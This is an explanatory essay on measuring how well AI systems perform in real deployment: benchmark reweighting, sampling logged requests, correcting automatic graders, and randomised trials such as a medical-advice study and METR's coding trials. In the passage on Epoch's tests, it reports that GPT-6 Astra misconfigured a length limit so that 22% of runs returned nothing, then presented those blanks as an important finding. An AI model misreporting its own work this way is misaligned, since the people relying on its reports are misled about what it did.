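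Reweighting assumes that the model does as well on the company's long requests as on the benchmark's. That may be false if the company's long requests are long for a different reason, such as a pasted chain of earlier emails. When Miller and colleagues reweighted SQuAD results by the reasoning each question required, they predicted almost none of the fall in performance on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

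Some real inputs may also have no counterpart in the benchmark. Suppose 10% of the company's requests include a photo of a receipt and no benchmark item does. An analyst who leaves these requests out and rescales the other weights in effect assumes that the model is 79% accurate on them too. Without that assumption, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 71%, if the model fails on every photo request, to 81%, if it gets them all right. If 30% of requests had no counterpart, the range would be 55% to 85%, and the company would have to label some of those requests to narrow it.

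A benchmark needs less adjustment if it uses tasks that someone already wants done. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) assembled 11 such tasks, including sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and screening papers for a research review. It kept tasks in which one class was much more common than the others. It also copied the conditions of use by giving each system written instructions, access to web search, and 50 labelled examples, roughly the number that users of one classification tool had been willing to label. The examples were drawn at random because a user with unlabelled data can't easily pick a balanced set.

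GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had an average F1 of 0.627, compared with 0.735 for crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers were not experts, and GPT-3 outperformed them on two of the four tasks that required expert knowledge. A company whose staff are experts would therefore learn little from the human average. The scores are far out of date, but the design is still useful to a company that has no logs yet. The company can find a task like its own and test a model with the instructions, tools and examples that would be available in deployment.

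### Labelling a sample of logged inputs

Once real inputs exist, the company can draw some at random, run the system on them and have people judge the answers by the users' standard. For a margin of error m and an expected success rate p, the number of items needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If a system's accuracy is around 80%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a random sample of 683 logged requests, and estimating it to within 5 points requires 246. The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so 683 requests are enough whether the log holds 20,000 or 20 million.

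A company can measure a new system's performance before launch by running it on requests that staff are still answering, without sending the system's replies. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. The company can measure how good the replies are, but not what customers would have written back.

The sample has to be random. Ratings that users volunteer are easier to collect, but people who click a feedback button differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of replies succeed, and 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Of every 1,000 users, 16 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied users respond, so only 44% of the ratings are positive, and collecting more ratings would not correct this.

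Random sampling gives imprecise estimates for rare requests. If 5% of requests are about refunds, a sample of 683 contains about 34 of them, and a success rate of 80% on those has a margin of error of about 13 points. Labelling another 200 refund requests cuts the margin to about 5 points. The analyst must then give refunds a weight of 5% in the overall average, because they make up a much larger share of the enlarged sample than of the inbox.

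Logs also omit people who gave up on the system and now telephone instead. Users who remain may learn which phrasings work, or start making harder requests. A company should therefore repeat the exercise. With 683 items each time, the margin of error on the difference between two samples is about 4.2 points, so a smaller fall could easily be chance.

### Correcting an automatic grader

Having people judge 683 replies takes days if each one needs a careful reading, so many companies have a language model grade the whole log instead. The grader's mistakes then become part of the result. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human judgments to correct for them:

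1. Run the grader on the whole log. Suppose it accepts 88% of 20,000 replies.
2. Draw a random subset, say 400 replies, and have people judge them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Compare the two on the subset. Suppose the grader accepts 87% and people accept 79%, an excess of 8 points.
4. Subtract the excess from the figure for the whole log: 88% − 8 = 80%.

The grader accepted 87% of the subset and 88% of the whole log, so the subset was slightly harder. The method adds that one-point difference to the 79% that people found in the subset, which gives 80%.

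The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and people disagree. If the grader accepts a share a of the replies that people reject, and rejects a share b that people accept, both as shares of the whole subset, the margin of error is

1.96 × √( g(1 − g)/N + (a + b − (a − b)²)/n )

where g is the grader's acceptance rate on the N logged replies and n is the size of the subset. Suppose a is 10% and b is 2%. The margin is then 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the human judgments alone. That is a modest saving, equivalent to about 150 more human judgments. If a were 16% and b were 8%, the excess would still be 8 points, but the margin would grow to 4.8, and the company would do better to ignore the grader. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the grader less weight the less it agrees with people.

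The correction applies only to the system and the period it came from. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how badly an old correction can fail. The nonprofit helps run the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as a ring design or an animated advertisement. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The developers also built an automatic judge and adjusted its threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then used the judge on two newer models.

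| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 11.7 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 10.4 points |

An evaluator who relied on the old adjustment would have overestimated both models' performance by a factor of two to three. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It erred partly because checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. In one bathroom redesign, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice the flaw.

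A company should therefore collect new human judgments whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the grader. The subset must also exclude any examples used to tune the grader, or the excess will look too small.

### Trials with users

All of these methods evaluate the system's answers. They don't show what people do with those answers, or whether people would have managed as well without the system. To find out, a company has to choose at random which people get the system, or which tasks it is used for, and compare the outcomes with and without it.

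*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes such a trial of medical advice. In it, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them at home. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search.

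The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient.

| | At least one relevant condition | Best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as people who had a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

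In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, participants can have included it in their final answers less than half the time. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

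Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. The researchers selected 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real users and varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. How well they named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

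The gap in identifying conditions may be smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them will do better.

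METR ran a trial with experts instead of the general public. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. A company that surveyed these programmers instead of timing them would have wrongly concluded that the tools saved time.

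In February 2026, METR reported a different result from a larger follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, leaving the trial with the tasks on which AI helped least. As a tool becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so a company should run its trial before everyone depends on the system.

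Trials also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% in the share of customers whose problem is solved, a company needs about 1,090 customers in each group. It should assign customers rather than individual messages to groups, because a bad automatic reply to one message may change how the customer writes the next.

### When deployment does better than the benchmark

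A benchmark usually gives a model one attempt, with limited tools and nobody to correct it. A deployed system may have several attempts, better tools, a choice of models and a person who checks the result, so it can succeed more often than its score suggests. Alex and colleagues pointed out that earlier tests of text classification could lower a model's score by denying it web access or by labelling the classes "0" and "1" instead of naming them, and could raise it by tuning the model on more examples than a user would have.

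The software and tools around a model, called its harness, can greatly affect its performance. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. A company that builds good tools around a model may therefore get much better results than the standard score suggests, while one that relies on a vendor's best score without using the same tools may get much worse results than it expects.

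Retries help only if something detects the failure. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its attempts are independent. One retry would raise the success rate to 96% with a perfect checker, or to 88% with a checker that detects only half of the wrong answers. But models often fail repeatedly on the same inputs. If the model always fails on 15% of inputs and its other failures are random, one retry with a perfect checker would raise the success rate to only about 85%.

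*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can vary across repeated attempts at the same task. The researchers asked OpenAI's Codex 5.2, since superseded, to write a program for the same statistical analysis 20 times. Three programs did not run. Eight of the others were about as accurate as the middle of the field in a 2016 contest between expert teams, and none matched the best. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Anyone would notice a crash or an estimate in the billions and try again, but the moderately wrong programs are more dangerous because their results look plausible.

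*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that benchmarks understate performance. Its subtitle says that they miss 82% of the frontier. All the authors are affiliated with Martian, which sells software for choosing which model should handle each request and would benefit if buyers believed this claim. They ran 21 models ten times on each question from 16 benchmarks and calculated how well an ideal system could have done by combining the models.

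| | Average accuracy | Average of the 16 reductions in error | Reduction in the average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | | |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| One attempt by every model, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
| Ten attempts by every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

The paper reports the figures in the middle column, which are averages of the percentage reduction in errors on each benchmark, with every benchmark weighted equally. Going from 97.4% to 99.5% accuracy on an easy programming test is an 80% reduction, while going from 40.8% to 49.0% on a hard one is only 14%. The last column, calculated from the average accuracies, shows smaller gains.

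None of these systems exists. "Best model for each question" relies on an oracle, a hypothetical program that always picks the model most likely to get a question right. A real program has to predict which model that is from the wording of the question. Fowler and colleagues correct for one source of exaggeration, the little bit of luck that probably helped whichever model had the best results in ten attempts. They also acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money. Even with a free judge, ten attempts by every model cost about 55 times as much as one attempt by the best model.

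A perfect judge also makes multiple-choice results nearly meaningless. On GPQA, the paper reports 100% accuracy with a single attempt by each model. But if 21 programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 99.8% of questions, and a perfect judge would pick the correct answer.

The basic argument is still sound because different models fail on different questions. A company can benefit when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as when a program can confirm that the figures in an invoice add up, but much less when checking is hard. Software tests are a common automatic check, yet METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed them.

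People can do the checking too. If a model's drafts are right with probability p, and staff fix a share c of the wrong drafts but spoil a share b of the right ones, then

final success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

If 80% of drafts are right, staff who fix 60% of the wrong ones and spoil 2% of the right ones raise the success rate to 90.4%. Staff who fix only 10% and spoil 5% lower it to 78%. At this accuracy, reviewers raise the success rate only if they fix wrong drafts at more than four times the rate at which they spoil right ones. People do not always improve on an AI's work. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which the AI did better alone than the doctors who used it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one.

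### Current models on real work

Newer models do much better on real work than those in the medical trial or METR's first experiment, but most of their work still falls short of professional standards. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reached 15.8%, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points on 240 projects. To try to avoid underestimating the models, the index's developers gave each one a full set of professional software and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had improved it. They report that this criticism helped but don't say by how much.

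Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work had an employee submitted it. An average that seems decent can mean little finished work. If a model met each of a task's ten requirements 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time.

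Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot without expertise. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that all six models it covered fell short of the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

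These results come from one small organisation that grades its own work, and another employer might accept more of the work. Rejected work can also save time if it is quick to repair, which a pass-or-fail standard does not measure. The tests can also understate how much work the models have taken over. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.
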